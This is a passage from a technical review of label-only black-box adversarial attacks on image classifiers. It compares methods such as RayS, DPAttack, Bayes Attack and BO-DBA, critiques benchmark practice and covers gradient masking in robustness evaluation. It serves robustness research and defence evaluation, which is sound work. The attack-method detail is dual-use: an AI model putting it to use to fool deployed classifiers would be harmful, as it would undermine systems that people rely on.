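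In untargeted attacks, GuidedRay starts from a noisy copy of the original image, and its gain over RayS nearly disappears. After 5,000 queries on ImageNet, with ε = 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of the images and RayS on 93.4%.

### Adversarially trained models

Wang and colleagues did not test ADBA on adversarially trained models, but the DPAttack experiments include that test. These experiments used 200 images per model and a budget of 1,000 queries, with ε = 0.05 on ImageNet.

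| Adversarially trained model | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 20.5% (290; 222) | 20.0% (211; 101) | 21.0% (205; 83) |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 44.5% (189; 91) | 45.0% (143; 58) | 48.5% (191; 90) |

*Success rates for untargeted attacks, with mean and median queries in brackets.*

ADBA also uses fewer queries on these models, but its higher success rate does not carry over. It succeeded on one fewer image than RayS on CIFAR-10 and one more on ImageNet.

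So far, DPAttack has shown a large advantage at small query budgets only on undefended models. On the defended models here, it succeeded on one more CIFAR-10 image and eight more ImageNet images than RayS, and on ImageNet it used about as many queries. A version with a fixed block size reached success rates of 22.5% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% on ImageNet, but the researchers chose that size because it gave the best average success rate in their tests. At other perturbation limits on the ImageNet model, from 0.03 to 0.10, DPAttack led ADBA by at most one percentage point.

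The new starting direction can even lower the success rate. With 500 queries on the same ImageNet model, an all-ones start with equal blocks succeeded on 45.0% of the images. Changing only the start reduced this to 37.0%, and adding the new flip order raised it to 50.5%.

Yuan and colleagues tested GuidedRay on two defended CIFAR-10 models, one with standard adversarial training and one with TRADES. With ε = 0.03 and 5,000 queries, its targeted success rate was 5.7% on both, compared with 1.3% for the best of the other attacks. The comparison did not include RayS, so it doesn't show whether GuidedRay keeps its advantage over RayS on defended models.

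## Bayesian optimisation when only a few hundred queries are allowed

Bayesian optimisation searches for the minimum or maximum of a function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times. It fits a statistical model to all the values measured so far and uses the model to choose the next point to evaluate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it for continuous functions with fewer than 20 inputs and up to a few hundred evaluations. The evaluation limit suits an attacker who can make few queries, but the label is not a continuous function of the image, and an image has far more than 20 pixel values. Two label-only attacks, Bayes Attack and BO-DBA, search a much smaller space than the full image, but they fit the model to very different values.

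### Gaussian processes

The usual statistical model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Suppose a single number t controls the search direction, and the attacker has measured a boundary distance of 6 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 2. Before these measurements, the Gaussian process models the distance at every t as a normal variable, in this example with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the distances at two points s and t are correlated. With the kernel exp(−(s − t)²/2), the correlation is 0.88 for points 0.5 apart and 0.14 for points 2 apart.

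Each measurement changes the predictions at nearby points. The new mean and variance at t are

μ(t) = μ₀ + k(t)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ₀)

σ²(t) = k(t, t) − k(t)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(t).

Here μ₀ is the original mean, y lists the measured values, K holds the kernel values between the measured points, and k(t) holds those between t and each measured point. Because y appears only in the first formula, the uncertainty for a given kernel depends on where the attacker has measured, not on what the measurements returned.

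### Expected improvement

The attacker now needs a rule for choosing the next point. The most common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new measurement would beat the best value so far, counting a worse result as zero. If f* is the lowest value so far, *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) gives it as

EI = σ · [zΦ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (f* − μ)/σ,

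where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table applies this to the example.

| t | Predicted distance | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 2 (already measured) | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 4.18 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Expected improvement is highest at about t = 2.8. This point is close enough to the good result at t = 2 that the predicted distance is short, and far enough away that the true distance could be even shorter. The uncertainty is greater at t = 6, but nothing suggests a short distance there.

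### Bayes Attack gets the same value until it succeeds

Bayes Attack, from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021), fixes the perturbation limit ε instead of measuring distances. It scores each altered image −1 if the label is unchanged and 0 if the label is wrong. The attack looks for the highest score and stops at the first 0, so every earlier score it can use to choose a query after the random starting points is −1.

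Suppose the two measurements in the example were both −1, and the mean of the Gaussian process was also −1. The predicted score is then −1 everywhere, z is 0, and the expected improvement is 0.40 times the standard deviation. The expected improvement is 0.24 at t = 1, 0.27 at t = 2.8 and 0.40 at t = 6, so the attack moves as far as it can from the points it has tried. A higher mean would have much the same effect, because the predicted score would then rise with distance from the failed points.

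Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the early values are identical. They reply that the Gaussian process still tracks uncertainty, which stops the attack from querying close to earlier points. This is true, but while the values are identical, the choice of queries does not depend on the classifier's responses, except that the attack stops when it succeeds. From the same starting points and with the same settings, Bayes Attack would try essentially the same series of changes on every photograph.

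### Coarse patterns in place of pixels

Bayesian optimisation works poorly with 150,528 input variables, so Bayes Attack searches a smaller space and converts each point into a full-size perturbation of the image. It uses a different space for each norm.

For L2 limits, the attack describes the change to the image as a sum of sine and cosine waves and varies only the strengths of the lowest-frequency ones. An inverse Fourier transform turns these strengths into pixel changes. The transform preserves the L2 norm, so the attack can enforce the limit ε directly on the strengths.

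For L-infinity limits, the attack chooses values on a coarse grid, such as 18 × 18 in each colour channel, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image by copying each value into a tile about 12 pixels wide. Copying doesn't change the largest magnitude, so the L-infinity norm stays the same.

Shukla and colleagues tried grids from 5 × 5 to 18 × 18, which have 75 to 972 values across three colour channels. Even the smallest grid has almost four times as many values as Frazier recommends.

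Earlier work found that smooth, coarse patterns make good adversarial changes. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reported that restricting random directions to low frequencies substantially raised their success rate. *Guessing Smart* (2018) used Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, to choose the sideways moves in Boundary Attack.

The best search space depends on the norm. On a ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 67.5% of the images when it searched over tiles and 59.2% when it searched over Fourier waves. With an L2 limit of 20, the success rates were 59.5% for tiles and 66.7% for Fourier waves.

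### Results with 1,000 queries

The table shows untargeted L-infinity attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries. The limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for the other models.

| Model | OPT | Sign-OPT | Bayes Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.7% (246) | 10.3% (660) | 67.5% (46) |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9% (332) | 7.5% (706) | 44.3% (72) |
| VGG-16 | 7.5% (251) | 15.9% (667) | 78.5% (34) |
| CIFAR-10 network | 12.6% (271) | 31.9% (679) | 70.4% (76) |
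| MNIST network | 2.9% (658) | 7.0% (682) | 90.4% (28) |

*Success rates, with the mean number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.*

Bayes Attack also did better in targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a looser limit of 0.1, it succeeded on 48.9% of the images, compared with 3.5% for Sign-OPT and none for OPT.

However, these baselines are weak. OPT and Sign-OPT reduce L2 distance, and Sign-OPT can take only about three steps with 1,000 queries. Shukla and colleagues cite RayS but did not test it.

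RayS had a median of 296 queries on a ResNet-50 at the same limit, but that median covers nearly every image, while Bayes Attack's mean of 46 covers only the easiest two thirds. A fairer comparison is how many images each attack defeats within the same number of queries. A mean of 46 implies that at least 54% of the successful Bayes Attacks took fewer than 100 queries, so the attack defeated at least 36% of all the images within that number. RayS defeated 25.0% within 100 queries in the 2026 experiments with DPAttack. By 1,000 queries RayS was ahead, with 89.5% against 67.5%. Bayes Attack therefore seems better than RayS at very small query budgets and worse at larger ones, although the two experiments used different images.

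### Is it the space or the search?

One of the paper's ablations replaced the low-frequency waves with random vectors and kept the Bayesian search. On the ResNet-50, with an L2 limit of 20, the success rate fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, so the choice of search space matters.

The second ablation ran Sign-OPT in the Fourier space.

| Model, L2 limit of 20 | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT in Fourier space | Bayes Attack |
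|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.5% (858) | 56.0% (903) | 66.7% (55) |
| Inception-v3 | 22.8% (838) | 34.8% (917) | 39.9% (69) |
| VGG-16 | 60.6% (858) | 70.8% (908) | 72.0% (49) |

The Fourier space alone accounts for more than half of Bayes Attack's lead over Sign-OPT on ResNet-50 and nearly all of it on VGG-16. The mean number of queries still differs greatly, which Shukla and colleagues credit to Bayesian optimisation. A simpler explanation is that Sign-OPT starts from a large change and uses hundreds of queries to shrink it, while Bayes Attack tests only changes already within the limit, so any query can succeed. A random search within the limit would have the same advantage.

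None of the experiments tests randomly chosen tile patterns, so it is unknown how much of the 67.5% success rate would remain if the attack used them.

Most of it probably would. Two random patterns in 972 dimensions are almost never similar (their cosine similarity is typically only about 0.03), so there is little need to steer away from earlier points. The Gaussian process also favours points at the edge of the space, where the changes are largest, but a random search can sample there too. If the attack clips its random starting values to ±0.05, as the paper's description implies, 96% of the tiles are at the limit from the start.

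Many photographs are probably vulnerable to a large share of coarse patterns. Some evidence comes from an earlier, score-based version of the attack, described in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019). It also searched coarse grids, starting with five random patterns, and its successful attacks took a median of six queries on all three ImageNet models. At least half of the successes therefore came within six queries, which on the ResNet-50 amounts to at least 37% of the images. The sixth query was the first that the Gaussian process chose, and the five scores it had by then can't reveal much about a space with hundreds of dimensions.

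The closest thing to the missing experiment uses a different space. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) generated Perlin noise from four parameters controlling its spacing, detail and banding. Their label-only attack used no optimisation and tried 1,000 random patterns on each photograph, with an L-infinity limit of 16 brightness steps, or 0.063. On a ResNet-50, at least one pattern fooled the model on about 95% of the photographs it had classified correctly, compared with only about 40% for 10,000 random sign vectors.

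Co and colleagues then compared random selection with Bayesian optimisation on Inception-v3. They gave the Bayesian version the model's probabilities, because an optimiser gains "minimal usable information if the output is binary". It succeeded on 92.8% of the images with a mean of 8.4 queries, while random selection succeeded on 91.6% with an expected 36.3. The Gaussian process thus cut the number of queries by a factor of about four but hardly changed the success rate. Bayes Attack doesn't have access to probabilities, so its gain over random selection is likely to be smaller.

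The same experiments may explain why Bayes Attack has a low mean number of queries but fails on a third of the ResNet-50 images. Co and colleagues found two distinct groups of photographs, one where most noise patterns fooled the classifier and one where hardly any did. A random search would succeed quickly on the first group and rarely on the second.

### BO-DBA models the boundary distance

*BO-DBA* (Zhang and Yu, 2023) avoids the problem of identical values by fitting the Gaussian process to the boundary distance g(θ), which OPT also minimises. A generator turns a few parameters into an image-sized pattern, and dividing the pattern by its length gives the direction θ. The main version generates Perlin noise from three parameters.

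1. It draws several sets of parameters at random and measures the boundary distance in each direction.
2. It fits a Gaussian process that predicts the distance from the parameters.
3. It measures the distance for the parameters with the highest expected improvement, adds the result to the data and fits the model again.
4. It stops when the distance is short enough or the budget runs out, and returns the closest adversarial image.

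The attack measures a distance with a coarse search followed by a binary search, as OPT does at the start. (The printed algorithm swaps the two branches of the binary search, as the printed version of RayS does.) Suppose the boundary is at distance 7, the steps are 2 long and the tolerance is 0.1. The attack queries distances 2, 4, 6 and 8, then halves the interval between 6 and 8 five times, for a total of nine queries. At that rate, 300 queries cover 33 directions. If the ray leaves the range of valid images without reaching a wrong label, the attack records a fixed maximum distance.

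The tolerance can be much looser than in OPT because, as Zhang and Yu point out, Bayesian optimisation needs only statistical information about each direction. Every direction that reaches the boundary also provides an adversarial example, so the attacker doesn't have to choose ε in advance.

### BO-DBA's results

Zhang and Yu compared BO-DBA with OPT and HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. BO-DBA had the smallest median distance between the adversarial and original images throughout the first 1,000 queries, in both the L2 and L-infinity norms, although it stopped improving after about 200. It also outperformed both attacks when a detector compared the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image.

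The BO-DBA paper states that earlier label-only attacks need more than 15,000 queries to reach the same distance. For L2, this figure looks too high. BO-DBA's L2 distance at the 50% mark was 4.88 after 300 queries, while the HopSkipJump paper reports a median of 2.30 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries.

The next comparison was with two Bayesian attacks that use the model's output scores. Each pair in the table uses the same pattern generator, with a limit of 300 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.063.

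| Generator | Attack | Success rate | L2 distance at the 50% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise, 3 parameters | BO-DBA (labels) | 84% | 4.88 |
| | Procedural (scores) | 89% | 17.21 |
| Enlarged grid, 48 parameters | BO-DBA (labels) | 29% | 16.69 |
| | BayesOpt (scores) | 51% | 12.63 |

With three parameters, BO-DBA came close to the score-based attack and made much smaller changes. Its changes were smaller because the score-based attacks aim only to find an adversarial example within the limit and stop as soon as they do. With 48 parameters, BO-DBA did much worse than its score-based counterpart. Zhang and Yu explain that it uses so many queries to measure distances that it has too few data points to model the larger space.

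The choice of generator had a large effect in a separate comparison of BO-DBA variants. The attack succeeded on 87% of the images with Perlin noise and 77% with Gabor noise, a texture of regular bands, but on only 26% and 27% with two methods that smoothly enlarge a coarse grid. Without any tuning, Perlin and Gabor patterns fooled the model on 27% and 29% of the images, compared with 5% and 6% for the enlarged grids.

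BO-DBA also lacks a comparison with random search, which the results of Co and colleagues suggest would be a strong baseline. If randomly selecting Perlin patterns takes 36.3 queries on average, it would succeed on at least 87% of the Inception-v3 images within 300 queries, at the same limit on the size of the change at which BO-DBA reached 84%. The test images differ, but there is no sign that the Gaussian process helps BO-DBA get within this limit. It may help shrink the change further, which the random search did not attempt. Testing this would require measuring the boundary distance along random Perlin directions with the same number of queries.

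Co and colleagues got varying values from labels in another way. They looked for a single pattern that fools a model on many images, and scored each pattern by the share of training images on which it fooled the model. With 50 training images, one evaluation takes 50 queries. Bayesian optimisation converged on a pattern within 100 evaluations, and that pattern fooled Inception-v3 on 71.4% of 5,000 other images. This is only slightly above the 70.2% needed to rank in the top 2% of randomly chosen patterns.

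### Has the approach lasted?

No later label-only attack on image classifiers seems to use Bayesian optimisation. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) covers OPT, Sign-OPT, RayS and ADBA in its review of hard-label attacks, but not the two Bayesian attacks.

One drawback is computation time. The matrix K has a row and a column for every measured point, and the time for a standard fit grows with the cube of the number of points. Zhang and Yu found that the running time of Bayesian attacks rose with each query, while OPT and HopSkipJump took about the same time for every iteration. They recommend BO-DBA when queries are expensive or likely to attract attention, and suggest using its result as the starting point for an attack that estimates gradients.

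Research on Bayesian optimisation has continued for attacks that see the model's scores. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) introduced P-BO, which uses a surrogate model's loss as the initial mean of the Gaussian process, so the process only has to learn how the target differs from the surrogate. On Inception-v3, with 1,000 queries, ordinary Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 89.2% of the images. Giving the surrogate full weight reduced this to 60.8%, but adjusting the weight during the attack raised it to 91.4% and cut the mean number of queries from 169 to 115. A label-only attacker could try the same idea with BO-DBA, using the surrogate's boundary distance as the initial mean.

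Label-only attacks for small budgets have instead relied on better guesses about where to search. SQBA uses a surrogate, and Park and colleagues report that its success rate was about five times that of their baselines with budgets of 100 and 250 queries. DPAttack relies on its starting direction, and on a ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05 it succeeded on 66.0% of images within 100 queries, compared with 67.5% for Bayes Attack within 1,000. Both attacks use coarse patterns, but DPAttack also uses the labels to improve them.

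## How close label-only attacks come to attacks that see scores

Under an L-infinity limit, the best label-only attack succeeds on nearly as many images as score-based attacks when it has tens of thousands of queries per image. It generally needs more queries than they do, and label-only attacks are still far behind in targeted attacks with 10,000 queries. Published results often don't separate how many images an attack eventually succeeds on from how many queries it needs.

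### Final success on two robust models

Chen and Gu compared all three levels of access on CIFAR-10. They attacked two WideResNets, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, using 1,000 test images, ε = 0.031 and at most 40,000 queries per image. The two score-based attacks were Square and SignHunter. Square changes small square patches at random positions and keeps each change that lowers the margin. SignHunter flips blocks of signs, as RayS does, and keeps each flip that raises the model's loss.

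| Attack | What the attacker sees | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 76.8% | 71.6% |
| RayS | Labels | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Square | Scores | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 50.9% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Weights | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| PGD with the C&W loss, 100 steps | Weights | 51.5% | 55.3% |

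*Robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.*

On the first model, RayS found adversarial examples for about 334 of the 1,000 images, compared with 347 for Square, 365 for SignHunter and 368 for PGD. On the TRADES model, RayS succeeded on about 281 images, and Square and SignHunter on 293 each. On both models, RayS therefore succeeded on about 96% as many images as Square.

The results are so close partly because these models limit how many images any attack can succeed on. The white-box attacks failed on more than half of the images, many of which may have no adversarial example within the limit, so any competent attack with enough queries should end up near the same figure. Chen and Gu report no query counts for these models, so the table can't be used to compare speed. They report that the robust accuracy under RayS stopped falling after about 10,000 iterations, so a larger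 budget would probably not have closed the remaining gap.

Sign-OPT uses only labels, as RayS does, but defeated only about 23 images on the first model. It trails RayS by 31 percentage points, nine times the gap between RayS and PGD, so missing scores can't explain most of Sign-OPT's weakness here.

Unlike Square and SignHunter, label-only attacks that measure distances also give the average distance to the boundary over all test images. On the adversarially trained model, this average was 0.038 for RayS, 0.060 for HopSkipJump and 0.202 for Sign-OPT. Each figure is an upper estimate of the true average, because the boundary points an attack finds are real but may not be the closest ones.

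On three other defences in the same experiments, RayS defeated more images than either score-based attack, which suggests that their robustness was overstated.

### What a score adds to each query

Square uses the score only to decide whether a change is better or worse. RayS can decide this from a label, by checking whether a new direction reaches a wrong label at the best distance so far. But a label can separate better from worse only near the boundary, so RayS has to find the boundary again by binary search after each improvement. A score-based attack can compare images at any distance and keep every query within ε.

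The four-pixel image from the RayS section shows the difference. Its margin is 1.2 − 1.4a + 0.9b + 1.5c + 1.0e. Suppose ε is 0.3 and a score-based attack tries the same directions in the same order as RayS, always changing each pixel by 0.3.

| Direction | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (−, −, −, −) | 0.60 | starting direction |
| (+, +, −, −) | 0.30 | better, keep |
| (+, +, +, +) | 1.80 | worse, discard |
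| (−, +, −, −) | 1.14 | worse, discard |
| (+, −, −, −) | −0.24 | wrong label, success |

The score-based attack succeeds on its fifth query. RayS takes 24 queries to test the same five directions and measure the last one. Five of these are fast checks, and the other 19 are binary-search queries to find the boundary, which is why ADBA saves so many by using fewer queries per comparison.

This example favours RayS because the margin is linear, so a direction that is better at one distance is better at every distance. On a real network, the best direction far from the original image may not be the best one near it. A label-only attack that starts far away may therefore spend queries on improvements that no longer help closer to the image.

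### Comparisons at equal query budgets

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the model, how much the model returns, and how much data resembling its training data the attacker has. For targeted attacks, they report that the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of the images with 10,000 queries, while attacks that saw every score succeeded on nearly all of them.

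The gap is wider for targeted attacks because the label doesn't change to the target class until the image reaches that class, so a label-only attacker can't measure progress before then. A score-based attacker can start from the original photograph and watch the target's score rise. Sign Flip and HopSkipJump have to start from an image of the target class, usually far outside the perturbation limit, and move it towards the original photograph.

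Many services return scores only for the highest-ranked classes, which gives an attacker more than a label but less than the full set of scores. Suya and colleagues give the example of Clarifai, whose models return scores for at most 200 classes. One score is enough for most untargeted attacks, because the correct class stays at the top until the attack succeeds and the attacker can watch its score fall. In a targeted attack, however, the target class may not appear in the list.

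Suya and colleagues adapted Square to targeted attacks on a model that returns only the top class and its score. The adapted attack starts from an image of the target class, so the target's score is always visible. It did worse than Sign Flip, which doesn't use the score, over most of the range up to 100,000 queries. An attacker who can see scores can also run a label-only attack, so a new score-based attack should at least beat the best label-only one.

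For untargeted attacks, some of the apparent advantage of seeing scores comes from a good starting pattern. On Inception-v3, Square succeeded on about 35% of the images with its first query, before it had received any scores. A label-only attacker who submitted the same patterns would succeed just as often. DPAttack's starting direction gives a label-only attacker a similar head start.

Having only labels may hurt an attack more when there are more parameters to search. In the previous section, BO-DBA came close to its score-based counterpart when searching over three parameters but fell far behind with 48.

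Suya and colleagues also compared Bayes Attack with RayS on Inception-v3. The Bayes Attack paper lacks this comparison, although RayS had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. Bayes Attack had the higher success rate at small query budgets, as the indirect comparison in the previous section suggested. RayS did much better when the attacks were compared by computing time instead of queries, because Bayes Attack's Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulates. The choice between them might therefore depend on whether the attacker pays for each query.

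### What BlackboxBench can and cannot compare

Zheng and colleagues built BlackboxBench to run many attacks with the same code, models and images. Its 2025 version covers 13 label-only attacks, 16 score-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks. The main ImageNet tests of the label-only and score-based attacks use 1,000 photographs, one from each class, and limit the perturbation to 0.03 in L-infinity norm or 3 in L2 norm. Each attack may make up to 10,000 queries per image if untargeted and 100,000 if targeted. Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 photographs, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

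This design should make label-only and score-based attacks directly comparable, but the published query curves measure different quantities. They plot success rate against the number of queries for score-based attacks, and mean squared error (the average squared change to an input value) for label-only attacks.

You can't tell from the mean squared error when an attack comes within an L-infinity limit. A change of 0.03 to every value has a mean squared error of 0.0009. Random Gaussian noise added to a 224 × 224 image, with the same L-infinity norm, has an error about 21 times smaller, because its largest entry is about 4.6 times the typical one. Two attacks can therefore reach the limit at the same moment and still have very different mean squared errors.

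The distances found by a label-only attack give its success rate at any perturbation limit. If the distances on four images after 1,000 queries are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, the success rate is 50% at ε = 0.03 and 75% at ε = 0.05. Plotting the success rate at a given limit against the number of queries would put label-only attacks on the same graph as attacks that see scores. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless leave label-only attacks out of their test of different limits, reasoning that such a limit does not apply to an attack that starts with an adversarial image and shrinks the change.

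The benchmark's written results still give a rough ranking. In untargeted L-infinity attacks on a ResNet-50, Square was the fastest score-based attack that uses random search, and SignHunter stood out among those that estimate gradients. Attacks that combined scores with a surrogate, such as MCG, did better than either. Among the label-only attacks, Sign Flip and RayS far outperformed OPT and Sign-OPT.

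The same ranking appeared in targeted L-infinity attacks on defended ImageNet models. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, while Sign Flip and RayS succeeded on more than 70% under every defence tested. MCG had the highest success rate of the score-based attacks, and its rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended ResNet-50.

BlackboxBench's figure of more than 70% for RayS needs checking. In the GuidedRay experiments, RayS found no direction that reached the target class on any of 1,000 ImageNet photographs within 10,000 queries, even though the model was undefended. BlackboxBench allows ten times as many queries, but its models are harder to attack and its limit is strict, so such a large rise would be surprising. A different starting direction might explain part of the difference.

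AAA, one of the defences in BlackboxBench, alters the model's scores to mislead attackers into changing the image in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the success rates of attacks that use scores. It doesn't work against label-only attacks, which don't use the scores, so seeing scores is an advantage only when they haven't been altered.

### Averages that leave out the failures

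BlackboxBench also reports query averages over successful attacks only, which, as the first section explained, can make a weak attack look fast. For example, in Chen and Gu's experiment on an undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump averaged 750 queries and RayS 574, but HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% of the images and RayS on 99.8%.

A fairer figure divides all the queries, including those spent on failures, by the number of successes. If an attack succeeds on a share p of the images, its successes take m queries on average, and every failure uses the whole budget B, then the number of queries per success is

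m + B(1 − p)/p.

With a budget of 10,000 queries, this gives about 41,000 for HopSkipJump and 594 for RayS. Zheng and colleagues sometimes divide the mean by the success rate instead, which would give about 3,800 and 575. Their method penalises failures but still understates how many queries failed attacks use.

A small budget also lowers the usual average query count. Suppose an attack needs 100, 200 and 9,000 queries on three images. With a budget of 10,000, it succeeds on all three and averages 3,100. With a budget of 1,000, it fails on the third image, and the average over the two successes drops to 150.

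### Attacks built for another norm

BlackboxBench runs most attacks under both the L2 and L-infinity norms, including some designed for only one. This puts attacks such as OPT and Sign-OPT, which minimise L2 distance, at a disadvantage under an L-infinity limit.

As the RayS section showed, a change with Gaussian entries must have a much smaller L2 norm than a sign vector to stay within the same L-infinity limit. At ε = 0.03 on a 224 × 224 image, the Gaussian change can have an L2 norm of only about 2.5. The L-infinity limit is therefore stricter for such changes than the benchmark's L2 limit of 3.

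Suya and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that, on neural networks, attacks that estimate gradients tend to do better at minimising the size of the change, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better within a fixed limit, especially in L-infinity norm. Sign-OPT's robust accuracy of 85.1% in Chen and Gu's table thus reflects a mismatch of norms as well as a lack of scores. Separating these effects would require comparing Sign-OPT with a score-based attack under an L2 limit.

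### Attackers with different resources

Access to surrogate models can distort a comparison between attacks as much as access to scores can. ODS-RGF, a score-based attack, takes its search directions from surrogate models, and its original evaluation compared it with Square, which uses none. Suya and colleagues used a simple method to give Square the same four surrogates. They first created adversarial examples on the surrogates, then ran Square only on the images for which those examples failed.

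| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square after a transfer attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as plain Square but more than ten times as many as Square with the same surrogates. Likewise, comparing a label-only attack such as Prior-OPT with a score-based attack would show the value of scores only if both attackers had the same surrogates.

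The choice of surrogates matters too. Djilani and colleagues report that robust surrogates raised the success rate of BASES, a score-based attack that searches over a group of surrogates, from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models. They criticise BlackboxBench for not examining such interactions between defences and attacks. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks that combine several surrogates, similarly argues that earlier evaluations were too optimistic because they neglected the choice of surrogates, robust targets, and whether the attacks needed to query the target at all.

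Attacks also use computing time, but this depends on the hardware and the code. Duwe (2026) left HopSkipJump out of a table of running times in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* because it was the only CPU-based method.

### One baseline, two very different results

Results for the same baseline can vary widely between papers. On a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's success rate was 19.9% with 10,000 queries in Chen and Gu's experiment, but 96.1% with 20,000 queries and a stricter perturbation limit in the Sign Flip experiments. Chen and Gu's figure looks too low, as the RayS section noted.

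The larger budget does not explain the difference, because HopSkipJump had already succeeded on about 48% of the images within 3,000 queries in the Sign Flip experiments. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because a 19.9% success rate on 1,000 images has a standard error of only about 1.3 percentage points. The ResNet-50 was probably not unusually robust either, since RayS succeeded on 99.8% of the images in Chen and Gu's experiment.

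Chen and Gu may also have run the L2 version of HopSkipJump. They write that they used the original paper's settings, but don't say which version they ran. Even the L2 version should have done better, though. In the original HopSkipJump experiments, its median L2 distance on a ResNet-50 was 2.30 after 5,000 queries. If the entries of a change that size were Gaussian, the largest would be about 0.027, well within 0.05. Real changes may be less even, with a few much larger entries, so this estimate makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

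In the DPAttack experiments, HopSkipJump's success rate was similarly low and barely rose after 1,000 queries. An attack that was merely slow would have kept improving, which suggests that something stopped this one, such as an unsuitable step size, a loss of numerical precision or a mistake in scaling the images.

Whatever causes HopSkipJump's low success rates, it does not affect every model. The attack did well in Chen and Gu's CIFAR-10 test, and in the Sign Flip experiments its untargeted success rate was low on only one of the four ImageNet models. The low ImageNet figures in several later papers don't establish the cause, because those papers may have used the same code or settings.

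None of these experiments isolates the cause. That would require running both implementations on the same images and model weights, then changing one setting at a time. Until someone does this, a large lead over HopSkipJump on ImageNet under an L-infinity limit is weak evidence that a new attack is better.

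## Using label-only attacks to expose overstated robustness

A white-box attacker can run any label-only attack by ignoring everything except the predicted label. If a label-only attack finds adversarial examples for images that survived a white-box attack, the white-box attack missed those examples, and the defence is less robust than the test suggested. In 2020, RayS and Sign Flip exposed overstated robustness in several defences this way.

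### A test that works in only one direction

True robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under the best possible attack, which nobody can run in practice. Djilani and colleagues note that calculating this accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer neural network. Researchers instead run the attacks they have, and each result is an upper limit on the true figure. When results differ, the lower one is the better estimate, because each successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check.

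A failed attack proves nothing, as Sign-OPT's poor results on the adversarially trained models in Chen and Gu's experiments show.

Comparing attacks image by image is more informative than comparing their average success rates, because two attacks with the same success rate can defeat different images. Suppose PGD defeats images 1 to 4 out of ten, and RayS defeats images 3 to 6. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they defeat six images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

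### How gradient masking works

Some defences make gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. The simplest way to do this is to make the model extremely confident.

PGD usually increases the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes, the gradient of this loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −(1 − p). Suppose the margin in the cat-and-dog example, 0.6 − 0.2a − 0.6b, is a difference between logits. At the starting point, p is 0.65, so the loss gradient is 0.35 times as long as the margin gradient.

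Multiplying both logits by 1,000 raises the margin at the start to 600, and 1 − p falls to about 10^−261. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD's gradient is exactly zero and the attack cannot move. Every image keeps its label and the boundary is still 0.95 away, so a label-only attack would proceed exactly as before.

Something similar happens in real networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% accuracy whose gradients were almost all zero. An improved version of PGD reduced the accuracy only to 79.7% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.2% with a loss that divides a margin by a gap between logits. Because of this division, rescaling the logits does not change the second loss.

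### Three defences that looked stronger than they were

Chen and Gu tested three variants of adversarial training whose developers had claimed state-of-the-art robustness on CIFAR-10. Sensible Adversarial Training stops altering a training image once it fools the model. Feature Scattering generates training examples without using labels, and Adversarial Interpolation alters both the images and their labels. Chen and Gu used the same settings as in the previous section's tests of two robust models.

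| Defence | No attack | PGD | SignHunter | C&W loss | Square | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 61.9% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
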